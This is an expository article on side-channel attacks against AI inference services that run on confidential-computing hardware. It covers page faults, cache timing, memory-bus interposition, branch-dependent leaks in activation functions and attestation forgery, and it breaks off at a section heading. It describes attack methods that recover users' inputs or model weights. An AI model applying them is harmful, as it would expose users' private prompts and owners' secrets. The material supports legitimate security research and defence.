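# Page-fault and cache-timing side channels on AI inference services, compared with observing the full address trace

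## Inference services, protected hardware and memory addresses

A side channel leaks information about a computation through its effects on the machine, such as timing or power consumption, rather than through its output. Two well-known side channels reveal which parts of memory a program uses. In the page-fault channel, also called a controlled channel, an observer learns which blocks of memory a program touches, and in what order, from events that the operating system handles. In the cache-timing channel, an observer infers which smaller blocks the program used from how long later memory accesses take. Both channels can reveal secrets without exposing the contents of memory, because programs often choose which addresses to access based on the data they are processing.

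Page-fault and cache-timing channels matter for AI because a large model usually runs on a computer that its users do not own, and sometimes on one that the model's owner does not own either. The full address trace is the ordered list of every memory address that the program reads, writes or executes. It is a natural standard for judging both channels because no observer of addresses could see more.

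### The parties and their secrets

An inference service runs a trained model on inputs that users send. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper on building such a service so that its operator cannot spy on it, distinguishes three parties. The model owner, usually the organisation that trained the model, wants to hide the weights (the numbers learned in training) and the architecture (the order and layout of the operations that use those numbers). The user wants to hide the inputs and outputs. The service provider, typically a cloud company, supplies the machines and wants to be able to assure the other two that it can see none of this.

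Some researchers count fewer things as secret than the white paper does. *PRIVADO* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018), an early design for running neural networks on protected hardware, treats the architecture as public and only the weights, inputs and outputs as secret. An attack that recovers the number of layers in a model would break the secrecy promised in the white paper but not in *PRIVADO*, so whether an attack counts as a success depends on what the service undertook to hide.

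Homomorphic encryption could keep inputs and weights encrypted from end to end, because it allows computation on data without decrypting it. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference, so a processor has to hold the inputs and weights unencrypted at some point.

Two further roles, the host and the co-tenant, can overlap with the three parties. The host is whoever controls the operating system or the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical machine. The host is normally the service provider, but may also be an intruder who has broken into the provider's systems. A co-tenant is an unprivileged program or virtual machine, often another customer's, that shares the hardware with the model.

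### What the hardware protects

On an ordinary server, the host can read all of its customers' memory. Protected hardware prevents this in one of two ways. An enclave is a protected part of a single program; Intel's version is SGX (Software Guard Extensions). A confidential virtual machine extends the protection to a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. The main versions are Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization-Secure Nested Paging). Customers can move existing software into a confidential virtual machine unchanged, whereas enclave developers generally have to adapt their programs or add supporting software inside the enclave.

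Encryption provides much of the protection. Under SEV-SNP, each virtual machine can have its own encryption key, which the hardware generates and software cannot directly read (AMD, 2020). A hypervisor that reads the machine's memory gets only ciphertext. SEV-SNP also guards against tampering by ensuring that a virtual machine reading a private page gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. TDX hides slightly more than SEV-SNP, because an untrusted reader gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext.

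The service also relies on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running. In the design Grover and colleagues describe, the model owner uploads the program, checks the attestation, agrees on a secret key with the enclave and sends the weights encrypted under that key. Each user then checks the attestation, agrees on a separate key and sends encrypted inputs. Only the enclave decrypts the weights and inputs, and it encrypts the answer before sending it out, so the provider carries all the traffic but cannot read it.

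Most of the arithmetic in a modern service runs on GPUs or similar accelerators. Some of these, including NVIDIA's H100, protect data by decrypting it only within their private memory and switching off debugging and performance counters during the computation. The main processor is still involved. In one arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, it only forwards ciphertext to the accelerator. In another, a program on the main processor handles the unencrypted data inside its own protected environment and re-encrypts it for the accelerator. In *TDXRay*, a 2026 study of side channels in Intel TDX, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues note that tokenization usually stays on the main processor. This step cuts a user's prompt into the units that a language model works with, and the memory it touches depends on the prompt.

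### Pages, cache lines and traces

Memory is a long row of bytes, and an address is a byte's number in the row. Each program uses its own private set of virtual addresses. The processor uses a page table to translate them into physical addresses, which are locations in the memory chips. A table with an entry for every byte would be far too large, so each entry covers a page, usually of 4,096 bytes.

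With 4,096-byte pages, virtual address 20,680 is on page 5 at offset 200, because 20,680 = 5 × 4,096 + 200. Translation changes the page number and keeps the offset, so if the page table maps page 5 to physical page 912, the physical address is 912 × 4,096 + 200 = 3,735,752.

When the table has no usable entry for a page, or the entry forbids the access, the processor stops the program and hands control to the operating system. This is called a page fault, and it is usually routine. The operating system may fetch the missing page from disk, correct the table and let the program continue. To do that, it has to know which page the program tried to access.

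Caches are small, fast memories in the processor that hold copies of recently used data. They move data in cache lines, usually of 64 bytes, so a page holds 64 lines. Address 20,680 falls in line 323, counting from zero at the bottom of memory. Reading a line that is already in the cache takes noticeably less time than fetching it from the memory chips, and an observer using a cache-timing channel measures that difference.

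If the full address trace is a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, then dividing each address by 64 and rounding down gives a trace of cache lines, and dividing by 4,096 gives a trace of pages. Suppose a program reads 20,680, then 20,700, then 37,000. Its line trace is 323, 323, 578 and its page trace is 5, 5, 9. Now let a different secret input change only the last address:

| Last address | Cache line | Page | Coarsest trace that shows the change |
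|---|---|---|---|
| 37,000 (original input) | 578 | 9 | |
| 37,010 | 578 | 9 | full address trace |
| 37,100 | 579 | 9 | cache lines |
| 41,000 | 640 | 10 | pages |

These are ideal traces. Real observers miss some accesses, see others that belong to other programs, and often cannot tell one cache line from others that compete for the same place in the cache.

### Why encryption leaves the pattern visible

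Encryption hides the data stored at an address but not which address is used. The host still has a role in choosing addresses because it must divide one machine's memory among many customers. Under SGX, the untrusted operating system keeps control of the page tables. In a virtual machine, the processor first translates an address to a "guest-physical" address, using tables that the virtual machine controls, and then translates that to a real physical address. Under SEV-SNP, the hypervisor manages the tables for the second step and can change them at any time, but AMD's design guarantees that such changes cannot make the virtual machine accept wrong data.

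In TDX, Intel moved the second set of tables from the host to the TDX Module, trusted software that Intel signs, and the host must ask the module for changes. The module accepts requests to block a range of memory temporarily, because a host has legitimate reasons to do so, such as moving a virtual machine to another server. Hornetz and colleagues point out that the host is also notified when the virtual machine tries to access a blocked page. Protected and unprotected software still share caches on all these platforms. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2026), a study of side channels on AMD's hardware, puts the resolution of page-table attacks at 4 kilobytes, the size of a page, and that of cache attacks at 64 bytes, the size of a cache line.

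### Three observers

The host is the strongest of the observers considered here. It handles page faults, decides when and on which core the model runs, and can limit other programs' activity while it measures. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker can study the same program on its own machine with known inputs, and can mix crafted inputs with those of real users. They note that, in practice, if an independent gateway distributes the requests, a host cannot ensure that a particular person's request reaches the machine it is watching unless the gateway colludes.

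A co-tenant has none of these privileges, so it cannot observe other tenants' page faults or schedule their work. It can only time its own use of hardware it shares with the model, and the provider's placement decisions determine how much they share. Each core has its own first- and second-level caches, so putting customers on separate cores prevents attacks through those caches, as Intel's *Security Best Practices for Side Channel Resistance* (2019) explains. Attacks remain possible through any larger cache that the cores share.

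The remote client has the least information. It sends requests over the network and times the replies, so it learns durations but no addresses. Intel says network delay and jitter make this kind of measurement harder, but cautions that better networks could reduce both.

Grover and colleagues also consider an attacker with physical access who taps the wires between the processor and memory. Hornetz and colleagues exclude physical attacks, as do Zhang and colleagues. The page-fault and cache-timing channels don't require physical access.

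### What the vendors exclude

The makers of this hardware have mostly, and openly, left page-fault and cache-timing channels out of their threat models, which define the attacks a product is meant to withstand. Intel's developer guide for SGX states that the technology gives no explicit protection from side channels and that enclave developers are responsible for dealing with them. It also states that an attacker with access to the platform can see which pages an enclave executes or accesses. The guide suggests fitting sensitive code and data within a single page, which is more practical for a cryptographic key than for a model with billions of weights.

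AMD took the same position for SEV-SNP. In a 2021 presentation for AMD, Singh listed cache probing and page-fault side channels among the attacks SEV-SNP does not protect against. In its 2020 white paper, AMD also excluded a related attack, in which the host identifies a program by its access patterns, on the grounds that the data in a virtual machine is usually more sensitive than the identity of the software. That is reasonable for a database, where the software version is hardly a secret. The reasoning is weaker when the access pattern depends on the data, and for that case AMD relies on programmers to write code that does not leak the data.

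AMD and Intel applied these positions to two research papers in 2026. AMD's February response to Zhang and colleagues, *SNPeek* (2026), classes all the techniques as known and out of scope, but notes that its Zen 5 processors have features against two other leaks the researchers used, through visible ciphertext and performance counters. Hornetz and colleagues showed that a host could infer users' prompts to a language model inside TDX. Intel's April response, *TDXRay* (2026), describes their method as "architecturally permitted observation" of shared resources, which software inside the virtual machine can counter. AMD's response in May, also titled *TDXRay* (2026), again found nothing within the scope of SEV-SNP.

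Both companies advise developers to write oblivious code, whose address trace is the same whatever the secret data. Intel states that a constant sequence of instructions is not enough if the memory accesses still vary. Cryptography programmers have followed such rules for years. Zhang and colleagues argue that, for general data processing, the available mitigations are either too specialised or too slow, and developers lack good tools for measuring how much their programs leak.

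Outside reviews do not necessarily cover attacks that leak memory access patterns. Google left them out of its assessment of TDX 1.5 "despite the known risk". A white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic lists side-channel protection as part of hardware isolation, which could reassure readers too much. TDX does provide some protection, with a countermeasure against hosts that run a virtual machine one instruction at a time. But Zhang and colleagues count page-level and cache leakage as unmitigated on Intel's, AMD's and ARM's confidential virtual machines.

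### Who runs AI on this hardware

Several of the largest technology companies now run AI inference on protected hardware, or plan to. In November 2025 Google announced Private AI Compute, a cloud service for its Gemini models. According to InfoQ (2025), it uses AMD-based protected hardware for work on both ordinary processors and Google's own AI chips. Hornetz and colleagues list Meta's processing of WhatsApp messages, Microsoft's Azure cloud, a proposal from OpenAI and a trusted loader for models from Anthropic. In *Private AI*, TikTok's Sun and Guzzo (2026) presented a design that processes users' prompts inside protected environments. By July 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) took the usefulness of the approach for granted and measured only how much it reduces computing capacity.

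Companies can promise the public more than their threat models cover. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* quotes Meta's assurance that "no one, not even Meta or WhatsApp" can read a WhatsApp message sent for processing.

Apple has been more cautious about what the hardware can do. In June 2026 it extended Private Cloud Compute, its system for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, from its own data centres to Google's. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) lists Intel TDX and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs as the foundations on Google's side. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple does not rely solely on confidential computing to stop attacks from outside the virtual machine, and specifically mentions side channels. Apple instead includes the host's software in what users must trust, and promises to publish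 all of the system's binaries for inspection.

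## Branch-dependent features and the full address trace

The program that runs a neural network sometimes has to make a choice, such as whether to write a number to memory. Each outcome leads to different instructions, and often to different data, so it leaves a different full address trace. If the choice depends on secret data, an observer of the trace learns something about that data. A branch-dependent feature is a recorded value that shows which way the program went at one such choice. Most of these features are single bits because most of the choices have two outcomes.

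In machine learning, a "feature" is one of the values a classifier takes as input. The term fits here because a single run of a network can produce thousands of these bits, and an observer can train a classifier on them. The number of bits depends on how programmers and compilers turned each operation into instructions. Most of the arithmetic in a conventional network produces none.

### Operations with and without a branch

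In an ordinary layer of a network, neuron i computes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs:

zᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ + bᵢ

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are weights and bᵢ is a constant called the bias. A matrix multiplication computes these sums for the whole layer. The program reads and multiplies each pair of weight and input in a fixed order, even when the weight is zero. The address of each number depends on its row and column, not on its value, so two images of the same size leave identical traces.

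Grover and colleagues say that convolution, the form that matrix multiplication takes in image models, accounts for more than 90% of the computation in many modern networks. They found the same regularity in batch normalisation, which rescales values by constants fixed during training, and in mean-pooling, which replaces a small window of values with their average.

The address trace stays regular only if the program does all of the multiplications. Some newer language models save computation with sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens. The input affects which tokens are selected, and therefore which addresses are accessed. *SparLeak* (2026), the first study of this leak, describes inferring attributes of users' queries and recovering individual tokens from memory access patterns on shared GPUs.

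Between matrix multiplications, a network passes each sum z through an activation function. ReLU (rectified linear unit), long the standard choice in image networks, computes max(0, z), which replaces a negative sum with zero and keeps a positive one. A straightforward implementation tests whether z is negative and writes a zero if it is. That write appears in the address trace only when z is negative, so the trace reveals one bit per neuron.

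Max-pooling shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small window, typically two by two. The program reads the four values in turn and overwrites its running maximum whenever a value is larger. With the values 3, 1, 5 and 2, it overwrites at the first and third, and the last overwrite marks the position of the largest value. Many programs use the same procedure at the end of the network to pick the class with the highest score, so the last overwrite there marks the model's answer.

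Grover and colleagues call all these patterns "assign-or-nothing" because the program either writes to one predictable location or does not write at all. In Torch, the machine-learning framework they studied, 15 of the 18 activation functions followed the pattern.

A table lookup can reveal much more in one access, because the secret is the position in the table. If each entry is 64 bytes long, entry k begins 64k bytes after the start of the table, and an observer who sees the address can work out k. In a table of 1,024 entries, this reveals ten bits. Grover and colleagues found no such lookups in Torch's activation functions, but language models depend on one in the tokenizer, before any matrix arithmetic begins. *OTRO* (2026), a design for hiding the tokenizer's accesses, treats this lookup as a demonstrated leak in confidential virtual machines, and a severe one because an observer can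 reconstruct the prompt as well as its length.

### Four neurons, four bits

A toy layer with two inputs and four ReLU neurons shows what the bits contain. Let the four sums be:

- z₁ = x₁ − x₂
- z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 5
- z₃ = 3 − x₁
- z₄ = x₂ − 1

Write 1 when a sum is positive and 0 when it is negative. Three inputs then give:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄ | Output after ReLU | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
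| (4, 2) | 2, 1, −1, 1 | 2, 1, 0, 1 | 1101 |
| (1, 2) | −1, −2, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0011 |
| (5, 2) | 3, 2, −2, 1 | 3, 2, 0, 1 | 1101 |

The program handles the neurons in order, so an observer of the full trace can tell which bit belongs to which neuron. The bits distinguish the first input from the second but not from the third, because ReLU's branch depends on the sign of a sum, not its size.

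Each neuron divides the plane of possible inputs along a line, and its bit records which side the input is on. Four lines can cut a plane into at most 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 regions, and these four reach that maximum. So only 11 of the 16 four-bit vectors can occur (ignoring inputs that fall exactly on a line), and the observer learns which region contains the input. More neurons divide the input space more finely. A real layer may have hundreds of neurons and hundreds of inputs, and therefore far more regions.

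An observer who knew the weights could work out the region from the bits, but one without the weights needs another way to interpret the bits, such as examples in which both the bits and the input are known.

### The *PRIVADO* experiment

In 2018, Grover and colleagues collected such examples and presented the result as the first attack of its kind. At the time, it was not obvious that a program that mostly multiplies matrices would leak useful information about its input.

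An early version of the paper used only two handwritten digits, 1 and 4, from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The network had a ReLU layer of 50 neurons near its output. The researchers ran about 1,000 images of each digit through the network and counted how often each of the 50 neurons was active. Neurons 6, 7 and 24 were active about 10% more often for a 4 than for a 1, while neurons 25, 34, 40 and 44 were active clearly more often for a 1.

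One difference of that size is weak evidence, but many together can be strong. If a neuron is active for 60% of 4s and 50% of 1s, seeing it active multiplies the odds of a 4 over a 1 by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Seeing twenty such neurons active would multiply the odds by 1.2²⁰, or about 38, if the neurons were independent. Real neurons are not independent, so an attacker gets better results by training a classifier to learn how much weight to give each bit.

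The revised version of the paper does this for all ten digits and for a second, harder task. The first model was a fully connected network with 538,000 parameters that classified 99% of MNIST digits correctly. The second was LeNet, a convolutional network with 62,000 parameters. It classified 79% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane and horse. Both models were small even for 2018, since the researchers also ran a network with 61 million parameters in the same paper.

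The attacker in this experiment controls the host and is also a customer of the service. It submits its own images, decrypts the answers, and uses its control of the host to obtain a trace for each image. Traces for different images are mostly identical and differ only at branches that depend on the data. The attacker records a 1 or a 0 at each of these branches, which turns each trace into a list of bits, and uses the decrypted answer as the label. It does not need to know which neuron belongs to which address.

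The classifier was logistic regression, about the simplest available. It gives each class k a score,

sₖ = cₖ + θₖ₁β₁ + θₖ₂β₂ + … + θₖₘβₘ

where the β's are the recorded bits and the c's and θ's are numbers learned from the examples, and it picks the class with the highest score. To keep the list of bits short, Grover and colleagues used only the last ReLU layer or the last two. In the digit network as the early version describes it, these layers have 50 and 500 neurons, so the classifier would have worked from 50 or 550 bits per image.

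With 10,000 training inputs, the classifier correctly labeled 97% of the MNIST images and 71% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with about 10% for random guessing among ten classes. These figures come from nine-fold cross-validation, which trains a classifier on eight ninths of the data, tests it on the remaining ninth, and repeats until every part has been used for testing. Far fewer training inputs gave nearly the same accuracy on MNIST, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose gradually as the training set grew, which Grover and colleagues attribute to the more complex images. The number of training inputs affects the attacker's budget, since a service may charge for each query.

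| Task | Model's own accuracy | Attacker's accuracy from the bits |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 79% | 71% |

The strong performance of such a simple classifier makes sense because it resembles the network's own final layer. That layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last ReLU layer. The attacker's classifier computes a weighted sum over the same neurons, but uses whether each neuron is active instead of its exact output. By that depth the network has already largely separated the images by class, and much of the information that separates them is evidently still present in which neurons are active.

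How the attack's 71% compares with the model's own 79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on which labels were used for scoring. The attacker learns from the model's answers, about a fifth of which are wrong. If the scoring also used those answers, a perfect attacker would score 100%, so 71% leaves a fair amount of room for improvement. If it used the true labels, 79% is the more sensible benchmark, and the attack came close to it. The early version's claim of recovering "inputs" is also too strong, because the attack recovers only the class of an image. For a service that sorts medical scans by diagnosis, the class may well be what the patient most wants to keep private, but the attack would not reveal the scan itself.

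### What the experiment assumed

The attacker knew the architecture, which *PRIVADO* treats as public, and so could tell which part of the trace belonged to the last layers. The attacker could also send unlimited queries and read the answers. Both assumptions are reasonable for a public service running a well-known type of model. *PRIVADO* also assumes that the program handles the neurons one after another. That assumption is less safe for a modern service, which may divide the work among many threads or combine several users' requests into a batch.

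The largest assumption was that the attacker had the entire memory address trace, and Grover and colleagues describe the results as a worst case for this reason. They add that similar attacks are possible with page faults or cache side channels, but report no accuracy for either.

The paper supports this with an example of one ReLU branch in LeNet. The traces for an airplane and a horse are the same up to the branch's test. After it, the airplane's trace includes an access to a page that the horse's trace does not touch at that point, so a host watching page faults could tell the two apart. This shows that one branch in one compiled program is visible at the page level, but not how many of the other branches are. That depends on whether the compiler happened to put the code and data for the two outcomes on different pages. The figures of 97% and 71% are therefore best read as measures of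 how useful the bits are to someone who has all of them.

### Formulas and the software that computes them

ReLU was one of several activation functions that Grover and colleagues considered. They cleared two others, sigmoid and tanh, on the strength of the formulas:

sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)  tanh(z) = 2 / (1 + e⁻²ᶻ) − 1

Computing either formula can involve branches, even though neither contains a comparison, because programs usually compute e⁻ᶻ by calling a routine from a mathematical library. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) examined those routines and found many branches.

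The exponential routine in Intel's library for SGX enclaves has 11 cases. If the input is above about 88.7, the result is too large for a 32-bit number, and the routine returns after 17 instructions. If the input is so negative that the result would round to zero, it returns after 18. Ordinary inputs take longer, and their path depends on whether their absolute value is below a tiny threshold, below about 0.35, below about 1.04, or larger. A sigmoid neuron whose sum is 0.2 therefore leaves a different trace from one whose sum is 0.5 or 2.

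A ReLU branch reveals only the sign of a sum, whereas the exponential's ordinary cases are mostly symmetrical around zero, so they reveal the sum's rough size but not its sign. Eleven cases could reveal at most about 3.5 bits per neuron, though the sums in a working network probably fall into only a few of them.

A framework can add its own branches to those in the library. In TensorFlow Lite, Google's framework for small devices, the source code for sigmoid returns exactly 1 for inputs above about 16.6, where the true value is very close to 1. It uses a shorter formula for inputs below −9 and the full formula in between. An observer could therefore learn about the same sum from both the framework's branches and the library's. Spielman and colleagues used both kinds of leak to recover secret weights from an enclave.

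ReLU turned out to be safer than the 2018 work suggests. Processors have instructions that select one of two values without branching, and a compiler may use them to translate max(0, z). In TensorFlow Lite Micro, a version for microcontrollers, the compiler did so when set to optimise for small size, which is the default. With optimisation switched off, it translated the same source code into a conditional jump, and Spielman and colleagues could detect the single-instruction difference between the two outcomes. They describe the default's safety as "more by accident than by design", and a future compiler might use a jump instead.

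### The survey by framework

Spielman and colleagues traced four functions through several frameworks to see how common the problem was. They followed each function down to the underlying mathematical routine, both by analysing the compiled code and by running it in a debugger. The table gives their results, where "leaks" means that they found memory accesses that depend on the data. Softmax, in the last column, turns a list of scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The libraries named are SGX's own and glibc, the standard library on most Linux systems.

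| Framework (library, compiler setting) | ReLU | Exponential | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Lite Micro (SGX, no optimisation) | leaks | leaks | leaks | leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite Micro (SGX, optimised for size) | safe | leaks | leaks | leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite Micro (glibc, optimised for size) | safe | leaks | leaks | leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite (glibc) | safe | leaks | safe | safe |
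| TensorFlow on ordinary processors (glibc) | safe | safe (doubtful) | safe | safe |
| PyTorch (glibc) | safe | not applicable | leaks | safe with AVX instructions |

The doubtful entry is the exponential in full TensorFlow. The published table marks it secure. According to the accompanying text, however, it is the only function that calls glibc directly, and glibc's exponential is highly dependent on its input. Either the table or the text must be wrong, and the text is more specific.

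Most of the remaining "safe" entries for sigmoid and softmax have the same cause. Fast mathematical libraries use vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. Programmers avoid branches in this code because numbers in the same group might need to take different branches, which would slow it down. Avoiding branches also helps keep the values secret, but only as a side effect. The secrecy may be incomplete, since some floating-point instructions can take longer for some values than for others even when the addresses are the same.

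Whether PyTorch's softmax leaks depends on a processor check. Softmax calls a library that uses AVX vector instructions if the processor supports them and falls back on leaking code if not. Inside an SGX enclave, this check typically goes through the untrusted host, which could falsely report that AVX is unavailable and trigger the fallback. PyTorch's sigmoid uses the standard library's exponential function and leaks whether or not AVX is available.

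The survey has gaps that matter for large language models. It covers CPUs, but large services do most of their arithmetic on GPUs. It also omits GELU, an activation function that Spielman and colleagues list among those common in language models. The label "leaks" describes the code and does not mean that anyone has demonstrated a theft. Spielman and colleagues carried out complete attacks only on small networks in TensorFlow Lite Micro.

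The survey nearly reverses the 2018 paper's ranking of the activation functions, finding ReLU mostly safe and sigmoid often unsafe. Whether an operation yields branch-dependent features depends on the particular compiled program, not on the function's name or mathematical formula. The survey therefore does not show that ReLU is safe in general, or that Grover and colleagues misread Torch's ReLU code.

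### Who could record a full trace

The easiest way to obtain a full address trace is to run one's own copy of a program under an instrumentation tool, which logs every instruction and every address that the program reads or writes. Grover and colleagues did this to test their defence, which rewrites Torch to remove the branches, and found no differences between traces across all the inputs in their datasets. This check misses any branch that the test inputs don't trigger, such as one taken only when an exponential overflows.

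An instrumented copy is therefore useful to a developer, but it does not give an attacker the trace of someone else's request. The host cannot add the instrumentation to the protected program either, because a user who checks the attestation would notice the change. A copy also needs the model's weights, which help determine which neurons are active. An attacker can study a copy of a published model, but if the model is secret, the attacker has to gather examples from the live service, as in the *PRIVADO* experiment.

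The other candidate is an observer of the memory bus, the set of wires between the processor and the memory chips. Even on protected hardware, addresses travel over the bus unencrypted because standard memory chips cannot decrypt them. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) exploited this on a working SGX machine by placing a device between the processor and a memory module to record the requests. From a single run, they recovered most of the sensitive data in the spell checker Hunspell and the database Memcached, both ordinary programs.

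An attacker observing the bus can see individual cache lines, whereas page faults show only pages, and doesn't need to interrupt the program. Defences that partition the cache or block page faults have no effect on this method. The volume of data is a practical obstacle. Lee and colleagues calculated that the addresses on one common type of memory bus amount to about 4.5 gigabytes a second, which would fill a 64-gigabyte recorder in about 14 seconds, although some equipment can stream compressed records for longer.

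Even a perfect recording of the bus falls short of a full address trace, because it contains only the accesses that miss the cache and the later write-backs of changed lines. Lee and colleagues counted this loss among their main difficulties and needed additional techniques, some requiring control of the operating system, to make more of the useful accesses visible.

The loss is a problem for anyone studying neural networks, because the code for a ReLU is a few instructions repeated many times and will normally stay in the cache while the program uses it. A large model mainly fetches its weights from memory, and a conventional network reads those in the same order for every input. Much of the traffic on the bus would therefore carry no information about the input. Lee and colleagues did not test a neural network, and their success with a spell checker does not show how much an observer could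 learn about a model from the bus.

### Recent attacks on the memory bus

In 2025 several teams published new attacks on the memory bus of modern servers. The most relevant here is *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), which used equipment built from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. Earlier work had cited a cost of around $170,000. *TEE.fail* was the first such attack on DDR5, the current type of server memory, and it worked against Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

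The cheaper equipment used by Chuang and colleagues did not capture a fuller address trace. It can observe only one memory channel, and Intel machines need at least 16 channels for SGX or TDX to work. The researchers also had to control the operating system to make the data of interest observable and to bypass the cache. They closely observed only a few chosen memory locations.

The encryption on these servers is deterministic, so the same data at the same physical address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who sees a ciphertext repeat knows that the data has repeated, and can sometimes work out what the data is. Chuang and colleagues used these repeated ciphertexts, rather than addresses, to extract the keys that Intel machines use for attestation, from machines that Intel's system rated as fully trusted. The keys let them produce attestations for unprotected software. In one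 demonstration, a front end for a language model passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running outside protected hardware.

For an AI service, a forged attestation is more serious than a leaked trace. If it leads a user to send a prompt to an unprotected machine, the operator can read the prompt directly, without needing branch-dependent features. The attack is therefore strong evidence that physical access can make address traces unnecessary, though it provides little evidence about the traces themselves.

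*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes a second attack from 2025, Battering RAM, in which the inserted device maps several addresses to the same memory location. It also exploits the deterministic encryption. Fixing this would require changing the encryption hardware inside the processor, and Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that a software update cannot make that change on existing chips.

Neither Intel nor AMD regards this as a failure of its product. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. The immediate remedy is to establish where a machine is and who looks after it. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation managing a machine vouch for it,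 since an attacker who cannot reach the hardware cannot attach anything to it. This helps more against outsiders and hobbyists than against the provider's own staff, whom Lee and colleagues named in 2019 as among the people most likely to attempt such an attack.

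## What page faults reveal

The host manages memory, so it can learn which pages a protected program uses through software alone, whereas tapping the memory bus requires physical access to the machine. The resulting record of pages is coarser than the full address trace but almost free of noise. Researchers have used it to recover a whole book from ordinary programs and, after adding finer detail, the weights of a small neural network.

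### How the host learns the order of pages

SGX lets a host mark an enclave's page as unavailable so that it can free memory for another program. When the enclave next tries to use that page, the host receives a page fault with the page's number. A dishonest host can also mark pages as unavailable when memory is plentiful, just to learn when the enclave uses them.

Before reporting a fault to the host, the processor sets the lowest 12 bits of the address to zero. Those bits identify the byte within its 4,096-byte page, so the host learns only which page was accessed. For a fault at address 20,680, which is on page 5, the host sees 5 × 4,096 = 20,480, as it would for any other address on that page.

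The page-fault record has so little noise because the host doesn't have to measure anything. Someone timing a cache has to judge whether an access was slow because of the program or because of something else on the machine. Before 2015, side-channel attackers usually handled this uncertainty by averaging over many runs. That worked for cryptographic keys, which a program uses repeatedly, but a program may process a private document only once.

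*TLBlur* (Vanoverloop, Sánchez and colleagues), which proposes a defence for SGX, illustrates the channel with a common method of raising a number to a secret power. For each bit of the secret, a main routine on page A calls a squaring routine on page B. If the bit is 1, it then also calls a multiplication routine on page C. A 1 produces the page sequence A, B, A, C, A and a 0 produces A, B, A, so the host can read the secret bit by bit. The paper defines a program as leaking through its page accesses if an observer can tell two secret inputs apart from the page sequences they produce.

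### Text and images from a single run

Xu, Cui and Peinado introduced the page-fault channel in *Controlled-Channel Attacks* (2015) and showed how much it could reveal. They tested two systems that shield programs from the operating system: Haven, designed for SGX, and InkTag, which relies on a trusted hypervisor. Inside each, they ran three widely used pieces of software that weren't written with side channels in mind.

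The main obstacle was that many functions share a page, so a single fault rarely identifies a function. The researchers solved this by looking at the pages the program had used just before. Two functions on the same page often have different callers, so a sequence of two or three pages was usually enough to tell which one was running. Finding these sequences required studying the exact compiled program in advance. Loading the program at a random address would not have protected it much, because the first two faults in each module were enough to identify that module.

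FreeType, which draws text, follows a different path through its code for each character. Xu and colleagues used it to draw the whole of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, 39,719 words long, and reconstructed the text from the page faults. They did this ten times on each system and recovered the text without errors every time.

The spell checker Hunspell looks up each word in a table, and the pages it touches depend on the word. About three quarters of the words in its dictionary had a unique page sequence, and more than 95% shared theirs with at most two others. Xu and colleagues used statistics about English word order to choose among the candidates. They recovered 89% of the book's words exactly on Haven and 90% on InkTag, and another 7% missing only a prefix or suffix. The text remained easy to follow despite errors such as "wine fairy of grill" for "winged fairies of Grimm". A language model's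 tokenizer also looks up pieces of text in a table, so its page accesses might reveal prompts in a similar way.

The third program, libjpeg, decodes photographs in blocks of eight by eight pixels. It takes a shortcut for any row or column of a block that needs little computation, so detailed blocks cause more page faults than plain ones. Xu and colleagues turned the number of faults for each block into the brightness of one pixel, which produced pictures that look like outline drawings. They could easily identify the important features in most of the 18 images they tried.

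Recording these faults slowed the programs down. FreeType took 3.7 times as long as normal on Haven and 32 times as long on InkTag, and Hunspell took 25 and 100 times as long. But spell-checking the entire book on Haven still took only 2.9 seconds, and Xu and colleagues argued that delays on shorter texts could be mistaken for the ordinary variation of a busy cloud. They had no performance data for SGX hardware, so the Haven figures exclude any delay from SGX itself.

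### Repeated use of the same page

After a fault, the host has to make the page available again before the program can continue. The processor then keeps the page's translation in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small cache of recent page-table lookups. While the translation is there, the program can use the page any number of times without causing another fault. The host can hide the page again only when it regains control, which normally happens when the program faults on a different page.

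Spielman and colleagues illustrate the resulting blind spot with a loop that measures the length of a string by reading one character at a time until the end. The loop's instructions fit on one page and the string fits on another, and the program needs both pages on every pass. The host sees one fault for each page and then no more until the loop ends, whether the string has 3 characters or 300.

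Page faults also don't reveal which branch an activation function takes if both outcomes use the same pages. A host that relies on page faults therefore misses an unknown share of the bits that the *PRIVADO* classifier used. Researchers have since found two ways to add to the page-fault record.

### Page-table status bits

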